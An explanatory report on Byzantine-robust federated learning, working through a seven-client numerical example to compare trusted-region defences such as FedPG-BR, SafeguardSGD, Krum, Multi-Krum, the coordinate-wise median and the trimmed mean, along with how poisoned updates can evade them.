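# Trusted-region filtering of client updates in Byzantine-robust federated learning

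## What goes wrong when a server averages updates it cannot trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the people and institutions holding them. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, and the server merges those changes into one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced and named the method.

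The arrangement is good for privacy, but because the server cannot look at the data, it cannot check that a client computed its update properly, or at all. Byzantine-robust federated learning studies training methods that still work when some clients send faulty or malicious updates. Many of these methods use the incoming updates to define a trusted region, a set of values that the server treats as credible, and then discard, shrink or down-weight whatever lies outside it. (The trust-region methods of numerical optimisation are unrelated.) The reason to use these methods is how badly plain averaging fails.

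### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, usually hundreds or thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split a round into five steps:

1. The server selects clients. With phones, it might take only those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model, which is a long list of numbers w (the parameters).
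3. Each client k trains on its own data, starting from w, and arrives at slightly different parameters wₖ.
4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server moves the shared model by the combined amount.

The difference uₖ = wₖ − w is the client's update. The function that turns all the updates into one is the aggregation rule, and the standard choice is the one McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging or FedAvg. If client k has mₖ training examples and the participating clients have m between them, then

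new w = w + Σ (mₖ/m) uₖ.

A client with twice the data gets twice the weight in the average. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' trained models instead of their updates, but the result is the same because the weights add up to one.

In the simplest version, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, a client computes the gradient of its loss, the vector that points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and the server moves the model one small step in the opposite direction. FedAvg lets the client take many such steps before it reports. A client with 600 examples that works through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps and sends only the net change to the model. In their experiments, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

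For anyone trying to spot a bad update, the two cases differ. Gradients are measurements that all the clients take at the same point. With many local steps, honest clients wander off towards their own optima, and Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, identify this drift as something earlier theory had largely ignored. (It isn't all bad news. They also show that extra local steps average out the random noise in individual gradients, so that with small enough steps the lasting error that Byzantine clients cause goes down.)

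### Institutions and phones

Federations come in two main sizes. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*), and each can take part in every round. The server can identify each client and record how it behaved in the previous round. An example is a group of hospitals that train a model together on medical images.

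A cross-device federation consists of phones or sensors, possibly many millions of them. Google's Gboard keyboard learns this way. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, at least 5 per cent of them drop out before finishing, and a given device will probably take part only once during training. The server therefore has no earlier updates from a device to refer to, and has to judge each update from that update and the others in the same batch.

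### The Byzantine client

A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector to the server. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. It covers accidents as well as malice. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) lists malfunctioning hardware, degraded connections and compromised local datasets among the causes. An honest client follows the protocol on its own data, however unusual the data are. The server aims to minimise the average loss of the honest clients without knowing which ones they are.

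Most proofs assume a very strong attacker. In Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, know what every honest client is sending, and act together. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also assumes attackers who have full knowledge and collude. Some of this is realistic. The server sends the model to every participant, so any client can inspect the parameters, and one person who controls several clients can coordinate them. Reading the honest clients' updates is harder, since those normally go only to the server. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, grade attackers by knowledge (none, partial or complete) and note that an attacker can move to a higher level as training goes on.

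A defence that works against the strongest attacker also works against weaker ones, which is the reason for assuming the strongest, but this assumption may be needlessly pessimistic. Avent and colleagues suggest that the Byzantine model could be too strong for an attacker who can tamper only with a client's training data, and that a defence built for that narrower threat might do better.

A defence has to assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove that if f of the n clients are Byzantine and f is n/2 or more, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee to finish within any fixed distance of the honest clients' optimum. Suppose three clients send (1, 0) and three send (−1, 0). Either trio could be the honest one. The server receives the same six vectors in both cases,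 so it gives the same answer, which is off by at least 1 in at least one of them. If the 1s were 1,000s, the error would be at least 1,000. A server with trustworthy data of its own would have other evidence about which trio is honest, but in many federations the server has no such data.

In cross-device training, the condition has to hold for the clients sampled in each round, which is harder than meeting it across the whole federation. If 30 of 150 clients (20 per cent) are Byzantine and the server samples five at random, Byzantine clients form a majority of the sample about once in 18 rounds. Allouah and colleagues trained a federation of this size for 500 rounds on images of handwritten characters, using a robust rule in place of the average. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients a round.

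The attacks considered here are mainly untargeted, meaning that they aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without lowering overall accuracy. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a classifier learns to label green cars as birds. Backdoors call for different defences. Avent and colleagues cite work by Bhagoji and others in which attackers holding 10 per cent of the participating devices could plant a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server, and the poisoned updates looked much like ordinary ones. The distinction is not sharp, since an attack that spares only a small subset of the data is close to a backdoor in reverse. Terminology also varies. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses "Byzantine attack" to mean the untargeted kind,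 while *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) counts backdoor triggers as Byzantine too.

### Seven updates in the plane

Real updates have thousands or millions of coordinates, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose seven clients with equal amounts of data send the following updates, which the server will average and add to the model.

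| Client | Character | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 2 | honest | (0.9, 0.2) |
| 3 | honest | (1.1, −0.1) |
| 4 | honest | (0.8, 0.1) |
| 5 | honest, unusual data | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 6 | Byzantine, crude | (−8, 0) |
| 7 | Byzantine, subtle | (0.5, −0.4) |

The five honest updates sum to (4.0, 1.1), so the server should apply their mean, (0.80, 0.22). All seven updates sum to (−3.5, 0.7), and their mean is (−0.5, 0.1). The angle between the two means is about 153 degrees, so the server moves the model in nearly the opposite direction. Client 6 alone causes this reversal. Without it, the other six updates average (0.75, 0.12), which is close to the honest mean even with client 7 still included.

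There is nothing special about −8. Let the other clients send u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, and let t be any vector the attacker likes.

If client n sends uₙ = n·t − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁), then the average is (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ)/n = n·t/n = t.

Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for any fixed linear combination with non-zero weights, so choosing the weights more carefully in advance does not help. In the example, client 6 could exactly reverse the server's honest step, to (−0.80, −0.22), by sending (−10.1, −2.24).

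An attacker must know what the other clients sent to hit t exactly, but not to do damage. A client that adds a vector of length L to its update shifts the average by L/n, and nothing limits L. A large federation is therefore no protection in itself. Avent and colleagues remark that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting. This is fair if the client's update has an ordinary size, but under plain averaging the client can send a larger one whenever the server selects it.

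An attacker can also exploit the weights in FedAvg, which depend on the size of each client's dataset. Shi and colleagues point out that clients report these sizes themselves and that the server, which cannot see the data, has no effective way to check them. If seven clients hold 100 examples each and one claims 900, that client's weight rises from 14 to 60 per cent. Its update can then dominate the round even if it looks ordinary.

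### The honest client that looks wrong

Almost any rule that screens for outliers will catch client 6, because its update is more than seven times as long as any other. Clients 5 and 7 are harder to catch, because honest clients' updates also differ from one another.

In federated learning, the data usually follow a different distribution on each client. A phone holds what its owner types and photographs, and a hospital's scans come from the patients in its region. *SpectralKrum* (2025) uses similar examples to argue that honest gradients can legitimately point in different directions. Under the textbook assumption that every client's data are a random sample from one common pool (independent and identically distributed, or IID), each client's loss is an unbiased estimate of the overall loss, and honest updates scatter around a common centre. When data are non-IID, one client's loss can be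 an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall loss, as McMahan and colleagues note when they define the term.

Theorists usually bound this heterogeneity with a single number. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume that at every model w, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient is at most a constant G². If the honest updates in the example each come from one full gradient step of size 1, that average is 0.23, and client 5 accounts for 73 per cent of it. A bound on the average allows one honest client to be very far from the mean, as long as the others are close together.

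Early work separated unusual data from failure less carefully. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are distributed among machines as a possible cause of Byzantine behaviour, and they assume that the correct machines all draw from the same distribution. That may be reasonable in a data centre, where the operator can shuffle the data, but in a federation it would cast suspicion on any client with rare data. By contrast, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* that a single shared model is the wrong target when clients differ. They have the clients learn a common representation while each keeps its own final layer. The server still has to combine updates to the shared representation, and some of those may be poisoned.

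In the example, client 5 belongs in the average and client 7 does not. Client 5 contributes most of the honest mean's second coordinate, which is 0.22 with it and would be 0.05 without it. The server has only the seven vectors, without the table's labels, and it cannot reject client 7 for being far from the majority without also rejecting client 5, an honest client with unusual data. Clients 1 to 4 are centred at (0.95, 0.05), and client 7 is 0.64 from that point while client 5 is 1.13 away. Client 5 also differs more in direction, at about 74 degrees from the majority's heading, compared with about 42 for client 7. Even from the true honest mean, which the server cannot know, client 5 is farther away, at 0.91 compared with 0.69.

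## How does a server draw a trusted region around its clients' updates?

To exclude client 6 but keep client 5, a server must choose a centre, a measure of difference, and a threshold. The centre is the server's best guess at a credible update for the round. The measure determines how much each update differs from that centre, and the threshold, such as a radius, sets how much difference is too much. Researchers usually publish all three together as one named defence, but the choices are largely independent and can fail in different ways.

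### The centre

The server can't use the mean as the centre, because client 6 alone reverses it. The median of each coordinate is much better. For the seven updates it is (0.8, 0.0), compared with a true honest mean of (0.80, 0.22). The first coordinate is right, but the second loses all of client 5's contribution because a median ignores how far out the extreme values lie. The server can also use an update that has more than half of the others close to it. Both methods rely on most clients being honest.

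Another option is to centre the region on the previous round's global update. Zhao, Shi and colleagues approximate the centre this way when designing an attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. Using the previous update needs no extra computation, and this round's attackers can't change it. But if malicious updates got through last round, the server centres its region on a global update they influenced.

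Norm bounding shortens any update above a set length, which in effect centres the trusted region at zero, meaning no change to the model. Nobody can move that centre, but a ball around zero has no preferred direction, so norm bounding treats the reverse of client 1's update, (−1, 0), the same as the original.

Finally, the server can centre the region on an update it computes from a small trusted dataset. FLTrust does this and scores each client by how similar its update is to the server's. Clients cannot influence this centre, even if most of them are Byzantine. However, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, prefer to test defences that need no data at the server, because a real server may not have any. A small dataset could also lack whatever makes client 5 unusual, in which case client 5's update would again look wrong.

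### The measure

Euclidean distance is the obvious measure. The updates from clients 1 to 4 are between 0.10 and 0.32 away from (0.8, 0.0), client 7's is 0.50 away, client 5's is 1.08 away and client 6's is 8.80 away.

In high dimensions, a limit on distance from the centre can admit an update with a very large error in one coordinate. Suppose honest updates typically differ from the centre by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates. Their distance from it is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A region of radius 10 also admits an update that matches the centre in every coordinate but one, where it differs by 10, a thousand times the usual difference.

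The cosine of the angle between an update and the centre ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). Client 5 scores 0.22 and client 7 scores 0.78. A client can multiply its update by 1,000 without changing the cosine, so a server that scores updates by direction needs a separate limit on length.

Comparing signs is cruder still, because the server records only whether each coordinate is positive or negative. Client 7, at (0.5, −0.4), then has the same signs as honest client 3, at (1.1, −0.1). But client 5 now has the same signs as clients 2 and 4, so this is the only measure here that doesn't single it out.

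The server can also filter each coordinate separately, which makes the region a box instead of a ball and lets the server accept part of an update. Dropping the two highest and two lowest values in each coordinate removes the 0.9 that client 5 sent in the second coordinate. It keeps the 0 that client 6 sent there, even though client 6's first coordinate is the worst value in the table.

### The radius

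The simplest trusted region has a fixed radius. The radius needs tuning, and a value that suits the large updates of early training may be very loose later, when honest updates have shrunk.

Many rules set the threshold by a count instead. The server assumes that f̂ clients are Byzantine and discards the f̂ updates that look worst, so the radius is whatever distance leaves n − f̂ updates inside. In the example, two clients are Byzantine. A server that knows this and ranks the updates by distance from the coordinate median discards clients 6 and 5 but keeps client 7. If it assumed only one Byzantine client, it would discard only client 6 and do better. With a fixed count, the server also discards f̂ updates when every client is honest.

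In the remaining approach, the server works out how far apart honest updates could plausibly be and distrusts any update farther out. Of the three approaches, only this one has a derivation.

### A radius derived from noise

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example, FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. In FedPG-BR, each of K agents runs through the same task B times, computes a gradient from each run, and sends the server the average of the B gradients.

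Let g be the true gradient at the current model, which nobody observes. The key assumption is that the gradient from any single run has expected value g and always lies within σ of it. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Take one honest agent, and let X₁, …, X_B be the errors of its B gradients. Each has mean zero and length at most σ. If they all pointed the same way, their sum would have length Bσ, but independent errors mostly cancel. Pinelis' inequality makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − p, the squared length of X₁ + … + X_B is at most 2 log(2/p) σ²B, where log is the natural logarithm.
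2. Divide the sum by B to get the error of the average. With the same probability, it is at most σ√(2 log(2/p)/B).
3. The bound has to hold for all the honest agents at once, and there are at most K of them. Set p = δ/K, so that the chance of even one exception is at most δ. With V = 2 log(2K/δ), every honest average is now within σ√(V/B) of g.
4. Two points that are each within σ√(V/B) of g are within twice that distance of each other. So the radius is 2σ√(V/B).

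With σ = 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, V is about 12. Increasing the data per agent a hundredfold, from B = 100 to B = 10,000, shrinks the radius tenfold, from about 0.69 to 0.07. The number of agents has little effect on the radius because it enters only through a logarithm. With 1,000 agents instead of ten, the radius at B = 100 rises only to 0.92.

The server makes an update a candidate if more than half of the K updates, including itself, lie within the radius 2σ√(V/B) of it. It averages the candidates, takes the candidate nearest to that average as the centre, and keeps every update within the same radius of the centre. If this leaves fewer updates than the assumed number of honest agents, the server starts again with the wider radius 2σ, which is sufficient whatever the noise.

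Fan and colleagues claim that the wider region always contains every honest agent's update, and that any Byzantine update inside it is within 3σ of g. They claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the same holds for the narrower region with σ replaced by σ√(V/B). Both claims depend on the centre being as close to g as an honest update would be, and the proof of this has a gap.

Let σ√(V/B) = 1 and g = 0, in one dimension. One honest agent sends −1, six honest agents send 1, and three Byzantine agents send 1.4, 3 and 3. All ten updates qualify as candidates, and their average is 1.24. The candidate nearest that average is the Byzantine 1.4, so the server centers the region there, and it runs from −0.6 to 3.4. The server keeps all three Byzantine updates and drops the honest −1. Nine updates survive, more than the seven needed, so the server doesn't switch to the wider radius.

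Fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine, so any candidate has at least one honest agent within two units of it, which puts the candidate within three units of g. This gives a weaker guarantee that everything the server keeps is within five units of g, so the damage is still bounded. To be sure of keeping every honest agent, the server would have to double the radius to 4σ√(V/B), or about 1.38 at B = 100. Fan and colleagues report that earlier work by Khanduri and others used 4σ, and they present their own 2σ as a refinement.

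The theory and the experiments also use different values of δ. The convergence theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5KB), which is about 0.0004 for ten agents and B = 48. The experiments used δ = 0.6, at which the bound guarantees only a 40 per cent chance that all the honest agents are as close together as the radius assumes. On the HalfCheetah task, in which a simulated animal learns to run, σ was 0.9 and B about 48, so the radius was 0.69. It would have been 1.21 at the theorem's δ. With three Byzantine agents out of ten, training still went almost as well as with ten honest agents, even when the attackers knew the filter and tried to stay inside it. But this result is evidence for a tighter region than the one the theorem covers.

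### Averaging over rounds

Honest clients' averages cluster tightly, and the idea of using this to catch Byzantine clients is a few years older. In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) considered having each machine average many gradients within a round, but rejected this because it would take too many gradients, roughly 1/ε² per machine in every round for an accuracy of ε. In their method, each machine instead computes one gradient per round, and the server keeps a running average of what each machine has sent. After T rounds, an honest machine's average should be within about 1/√T of the average true gradient (leaving out constants and logarithms). The server removes any machine whose average is farther away.

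A Byzantine machine could still push consistently in a harmful direction by amounts small enough to pass as noise. So the server also keeps a running average of how strongly each machine's gradients point along the line from the starting model to the current one, and applies the same kind of test to it. Alistarh and colleagues prove that for convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, machines that pass both tests can do only negligible harm.

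Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to losses with many valleys, such as those of neural networks. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, sums each machine's gradients over a short window of rounds and a long one. Each window has a threshold 𝔗 that grows with the square root of the window's length. For each window, the server picks as its centre any machine whose sum is within 𝔗 of more than half of the others. It permanently removes every machine farther than 2𝔗 from the centre in either window. Doubling the threshold, which FedPG-BR does not do, keeps all honest machines inside the region, because the centre is within 𝔗 of some honest machine and that machine is within 𝔗 of every other honest one.

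Long windows help expose small, persistent attacks. A machine that adds the same small vector to its gradient every round will pass any single-round test if the vector is smaller than the noise. But when the window is four times as long, the sum of the added vectors is four times as large while the threshold only doubles, so the sum exceeds the threshold once the window is long enough.

The server must recognise each machine from one round to the next, which is reasonable for a group of hospitals but mostly impossible for phones. FedPG-BR assumes the server can't track agents' histories, so it averages over the B runs within a round instead, an approach Alistarh and colleagues had found too inefficient.

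### When honest clients have different data

All three filters assume that honest clients are estimating the same gradient. Alistarh and colleagues have every machine sample from one distribution, Allen-Zhu and colleagues give every honest machine the same expected gradient, and Fan and colleagues list their assumption of identical agents as a limitation. This assumption is usually false in federated learning, so the derivation fails at step 1.

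If client k's data comes from its own distribution, the average of its B gradients converges to its own gradient gₖ rather than g as B grows. Its errors relative to g then have a nonzero mean, so averaging doesn't cancel them. Suppose two hospitals have true gradients 0.5 apart. At B = 100, the trusted region has radius 0.69 and can contain both gradients. At B = 10,000, the radius is 0.07, which is too small for any region to contain both. Increasing B therefore makes the server more certain to reject at least one hospital's update, even though each hospital is measuring its gradient more accurately.

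Averaging over rounds makes this worse, because an honest client with unusual data differs from the others in much the same way every round, and so does an attacker who adds the same small vector each time. SafeguardSGD would permanently remove either of them.

The natural fix is to widen the region. If every honest client's gradient is within D of the honest mean, a radius of 2σ√(V/B) + 2D covers the distance between any two of them. But D doesn't shrink with more data, and the server needs a value for it. The usual heterogeneity bound G² doesn't give D directly, because it limits only the average squared distance from the honest mean. With H honest clients, a single one can be as far as G√(H − 1) from that mean. For the five honest clients in the example, this limit is about 0.95, and client 5 nearly reaches it at 0.91. With 101 honest clients, the limit would be 10G, and a region that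 wide could easily include client 7 as well.

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) separately bounds the two sources of spread, the noise in each client's gradients and the dissimilarity between clients' data. Its filter tolerates up to a quarter of clients being Byzantine, compared with almost half for the filters that assume identical data, and it finds only an approximately optimal model. For a federation, its guarantee still seems more trustworthy than a sharper one that assumes all clients hold the same data.

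### Hard, semi-soft and soft boundaries

Zhao and colleagues propose classifying defences by how the server treats updates outside the trusted region. With a hard boundary, the server excludes these updates from that round's aggregation. With a semi-soft boundary, it uses some characteristic of the updates to weaken suspicious ones. With a soft boundary, it weakens them with a smoothing function. Zhao and colleagues also separate rules that judge whole updates from rules that judge single coordinates. They developed the scheme to target each type of boundary with an attack.

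They describe the three types in words and pictures. This report restates them as weight functions to make the differences easier to check. Let r be an update's distance from the centre, ρ the radius, and c a score for the client, such as the cosine. The server multiplies each update's deviation from the centre by a weight w.

- Hard: w = 1 if r ≤ ρ, and w = 0 otherwise.
- Soft: w = 1 if r ≤ ρ, and w = ρ/r otherwise. Other falling curves would serve, as long as they never reach zero.
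- Semi-soft: w depends on c, for instance w = c if c is positive and w = 0 otherwise.

Here are the weights for four of the seven clients, with the coordinate median as the centre and ρ = 1.

| Client | Distance r | Cosine c | Hard | Soft | Semi-soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5, honest, unusual data | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 6, Byzantine, crude | 8.80 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
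| 7, Byzantine, subtle | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

Client 5 is just outside the boundary, so a hard rule discards its update, while a soft rule barely changes it. But the soft rule also leaves client 6 with an influence of 0.11 × 8.8, or about 1, because its small weight multiplies a large distance. Its influence would be the same if it were a million units away. None of the three rules does much about client 7.

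Statisticians have used such weights for decades to fit models to data with outliers. The soft function above is the weight function of Peter Huber's 1964 estimator, and the hard function is plain outlier rejection. John Tukey's biweight, w = (1 − (r/ρ)²)² inside the radius and zero outside, could be called soft because it falls gradually or hard because it reaches zero. "Semi-soft" mostly refers to what the server bases the weight on, rather than to the shape of the function.

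Several of Zhao and colleagues' classifications are hard to defend. They count plain FedAvg as soft, although it has no boundary and weights each update by how much data the client claims to have, regardless of the update itself. If FedAvg is soft, then a method can be soft and offer no protection. They also list FLAME as soft and Multi-Krum as hard, although they describe both as selecting k updates. FLAME does discard clients, since it groups the updates and drops those outside the main group before clipping the rest and adding noise.

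The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It works on whole vectors rather than single coordinates, and it has no hard cutoff. Each vector's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the median, so even the most remote one keeps some influence. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) averages the gradients in batches, then takes the geometric median of those averages.

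The distinction between semi-soft and soft boundaries is the weakest part of the scheme. Both weaken suspicious updates, and their definitions differ only in whether the server uses a "characteristic" or a "smoothing function" to do so. Zhao and colleagues' example of a soft weight is the Gompertz curve, C = a·exp(b·exp(c·r)), where a, b and c are constants and r is now the client's tolerance score. With b and c negative, the weight rises smoothly towards a as the score improves. But a weight computed from a client's score would also count as semi-soft.

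The labels "hard" and "soft" describe single steps better than whole defences. FLAME, for example, combines a hard step, grouping, with a soft one, clipping.

### Filter, re-weigh or modify

In a survey of how researchers test defences, Khan and colleagues classify the defences by what the server does to an update. Filtering removes all or part of an update. Re-weighing gives each update a weight that reflects how malicious it seems, based on its similarity to a reference, its loss on data at the server, or the solution to an optimisation problem. Modification changes the update itself, for example by clipping it. Khan and colleagues also record what information the server has and when the defence acts, so their scheme can include defences with no trusted region, such as FedRecover, which repairs a model after a poisoned training run has finished.

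In the table, a dash means that the classification does not place the rule.

| Rule | What the server does | Zhao and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | averages everything | soft | – |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | keeps updates with close neighbours | hard | filtering, whole updates |
| Median | takes the middle value of each coordinate | hard, by coordinate | filtering, by coordinate |
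| Trimmed mean | drops the extremes of each coordinate | hard, by coordinate | filtering, by coordinate |
| Geometric median | minimises total distance to the updates | hard, by coordinate | filtering (as "GeometricMean") |
| Bulyan | selects updates, then trims coordinates | hard, by coordinate | – |
| DnC | drops updates that stand out along a main direction of variation | hard | – |
| FLDetector | removes clients that depart from predictions based on their history | hard | filtering, by a metric |
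| SignGuard | screens lengths and signs, then limits length | hard | modification, by clipping |
| FoolsGold | down-weights clients that resemble one another | semi-soft | – |
| RoseAgg | counters colluding clients | semi-soft | – |
| FLTrust | weights updates by similarity to its own | – | re-weighing, by similarity |
| Norm bounding | shortens long updates | – | modification, by clipping |
| FLAME | drops outliers, clips the rest, adds noise | soft | – |
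| RLR | adjusts the learning rate | soft | – |

The two schemes mostly agree on how to classify rules that discard updates, but they label SignGuard differently. SignGuard removes suspicious updates and also limits the length of the others, so each label describes only part of what it does.

Khan and colleagues' categories are easier to apply, because a defence's code usually shows which operation it performs. But they also overlap, since giving an update a weight of zero filters it out. Norm bounding, their standard case of modification, is also re-weighing with the soft weight function and a centre at zero, because clipping an update of length L to length ρ multiplies it by ρ/L.

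## Which updates does a hard boundary admit?

Among the best-known rules with a hard boundary, Krum and Multi-Krum accept or reject whole updates, the median and the trimmed mean filter each coordinate separately, and Bulyan first selects whole updates and then filters each coordinate of those it keeps.

The seven updates from the first section are enough to run most of these rules by hand, with f̂ = 2.

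### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues explain how two colluding clients can defeat a server that simply adopts the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Total squared distance is smallest at the average, so one attacker sends an extreme update to drag the average away, and the other sends the resulting average. Client 6 already sends (−8, 0). If client 7 sent (−0.67, 0.18), the average of the other six updates, its update would equal the average of all seven. The server would then be certain to choose it, and would move the model backwards.

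Their alternative is Krum (the name of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire), which leaves remote updates out of the sum:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client i, it finds the n − f̂ − 2 updates closest to uᵢ, not counting uᵢ itself.
3. It adds up the squared distances from uᵢ to those neighbours. The total is client i's score.
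4. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

With seven clients and f̂ = 2, each score uses three neighbours.

| Client | Three nearest clients | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 3, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2, honest | 4, 1, 3 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3, honest | 1, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 4, honest | 2, 1, 3 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 | 0.20 |
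| 5, honest, unusual data | 2, 4, 1 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.45 | 3.43 |
| 6, Byzantine, crude | 5, 7, 4 | 68.05, 72.41, 77.45 | 217.91 |
| 7, Byzantine, subtle | 4, 1, 3 | 0.34, 0.41, 0.45 | 1.20 |

The server adopts client 1's update, (1.0, 0.0). The trick with the average no longer works, because client 7 would score about 5.9 at (−0.67, 0.18).

Krum can still select a Byzantine client's update, but only if it is close to what honest clients send. To be selected here, the update would need a score no higher than client 1's 0.12. Only one other client is Byzantine, so at least two of the update's three neighbours would be honest, and it would have to be within √0.12, or about 0.35, of each of them.

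This argument needs enough neighbours. With five clients, two of them Byzantine, each score would use only one neighbour. The two attackers could send identical vectors, both score zero, and win with any vector they liked. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so seven clients is the minimum for two attackers. They left open whether the requirement could be relaxed. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that adds one more neighbour to each score, and proves it robust whenever f is less than n/2. Five clients would then be enough. (The extra neighbour doesn't change the winner in the example, although client 1 now beats client 4 by only 0.53 to 0.54.)

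Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested the standard rules on medical federations of four and six hospitals. Krum requires at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f faulty ones, so four hospitals are too few for even one faulty participant, and six are too few for two.

Krum also wastes most of the data. If the honest updates are noisy, the server adopts all the noise in one of them instead of averaging some of it away. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several low-scoring updates. In Blanchard and colleagues' original version, the server selects an update with Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats until it has m updates. That requires n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, which rules it out for seven clients with two attackers. They also mention an alternative that requires less computation, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the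 m lowest-scoring updates, but they had no proof that it was safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) study this one-shot version in *Byzantine Machine Learning* and bound its robustness coefficient. m is usually set to n − f̂.

In the example, m is 5, so the server keeps clients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Their average is (0.86, −0.04), compared with an honest mean of (0.80, 0.22). The first coordinate is about right, but the second has the wrong sign, because the server rejected client 5 and accepted client 7.

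### When client 7 crosses the line

Client 7's score is ten times client 1's, but each update has a weight of one fifth in the average. Multi-Krum uses the scores only to rank the clients, so client 7 can make its update worse without losing any weight, as long as its score stays below client 5's 3.43.

Suppose client 7 keeps its first coordinate at 0.5 and lowers its second to y. When y is at or below −0.4, its three nearest neighbours are clients 1, 3 and 4, and its score is 0.72 + 3y². At y = −0.94, the score is 3.37, and the server still accepts the update and outputs (0.86, −0.15). At y = −0.96, the score is 3.48, so the server rejects client 7 and accepts client 5 instead. The output is then (0.80, 0.22), which is exactly the honest mean.

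A change of 0.02 in client 7's update moved the output by 0.37, compared with about 0.003 under plain averaging. The filter now excludes client 7's update, so moving it further out, even to −1,000,000, would not change the output again. Because the filter does nothing to limit updates just inside the boundary, client 7 can do more damage with moderate values than with extreme ones.

The jump can be even larger. Bareilles and colleagues prove a limit on how well Multi-Krum can do by considering two equal groups of clients on either side of a central one. For example, suppose there are ten clients and f̂ = 3, and three clients send −1, four send 0 and three send 0.99. The server keeps seven updates, which are the middle four and the three from the outer group nearer to them, and their average is 0.42. If the last three clients send 1.01 instead, the server keeps the other outer group and the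 average becomes −0.43. Either outer group could consist of honest clients with unusual data, so a meaningless difference could reverse the direction of the server's update.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the two standard rules that work one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value in each coordinate. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Neither rule requires computing distances between clients' updates. Trimming leaves n − 2f̂ values, so 2f̂ + 1 clients are enough.

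Here are the sorted values, with the client's number in brackets.

| Coordinate | Two lowest, dropped | Middle three, kept | Two highest, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −8 (6), 0.2 (5) | 0.5 (7), 0.8 (4), 0.9 (2) | 1.0 (1), 1.1 (3) |
| Second | −0.4 (7), −0.1 (3) | 0 (1), 0 (6), 0.1 (4) | 0.2 (2), 0.9 (5) |

The median is (0.80, 0.00) and the trimmed mean is about (0.73, 0.03). Only client 4 has both of its values in the trimmed mean. The server drops both of client 5's values, as expected, but it also drops both of client 3's, although client 3 is honest and fairly typical. Each Byzantine client contributes one value.

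Those two values do limited harm, because any value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest ones. If a Byzantine value higher than every honest value survived, the f̂ values the server dropped from the top would be at least as high, and so also Byzantine. That would make at least f̂ + 1 Byzantine clients, but by assumption there are at most f̂. The same argument applies at the bottom.

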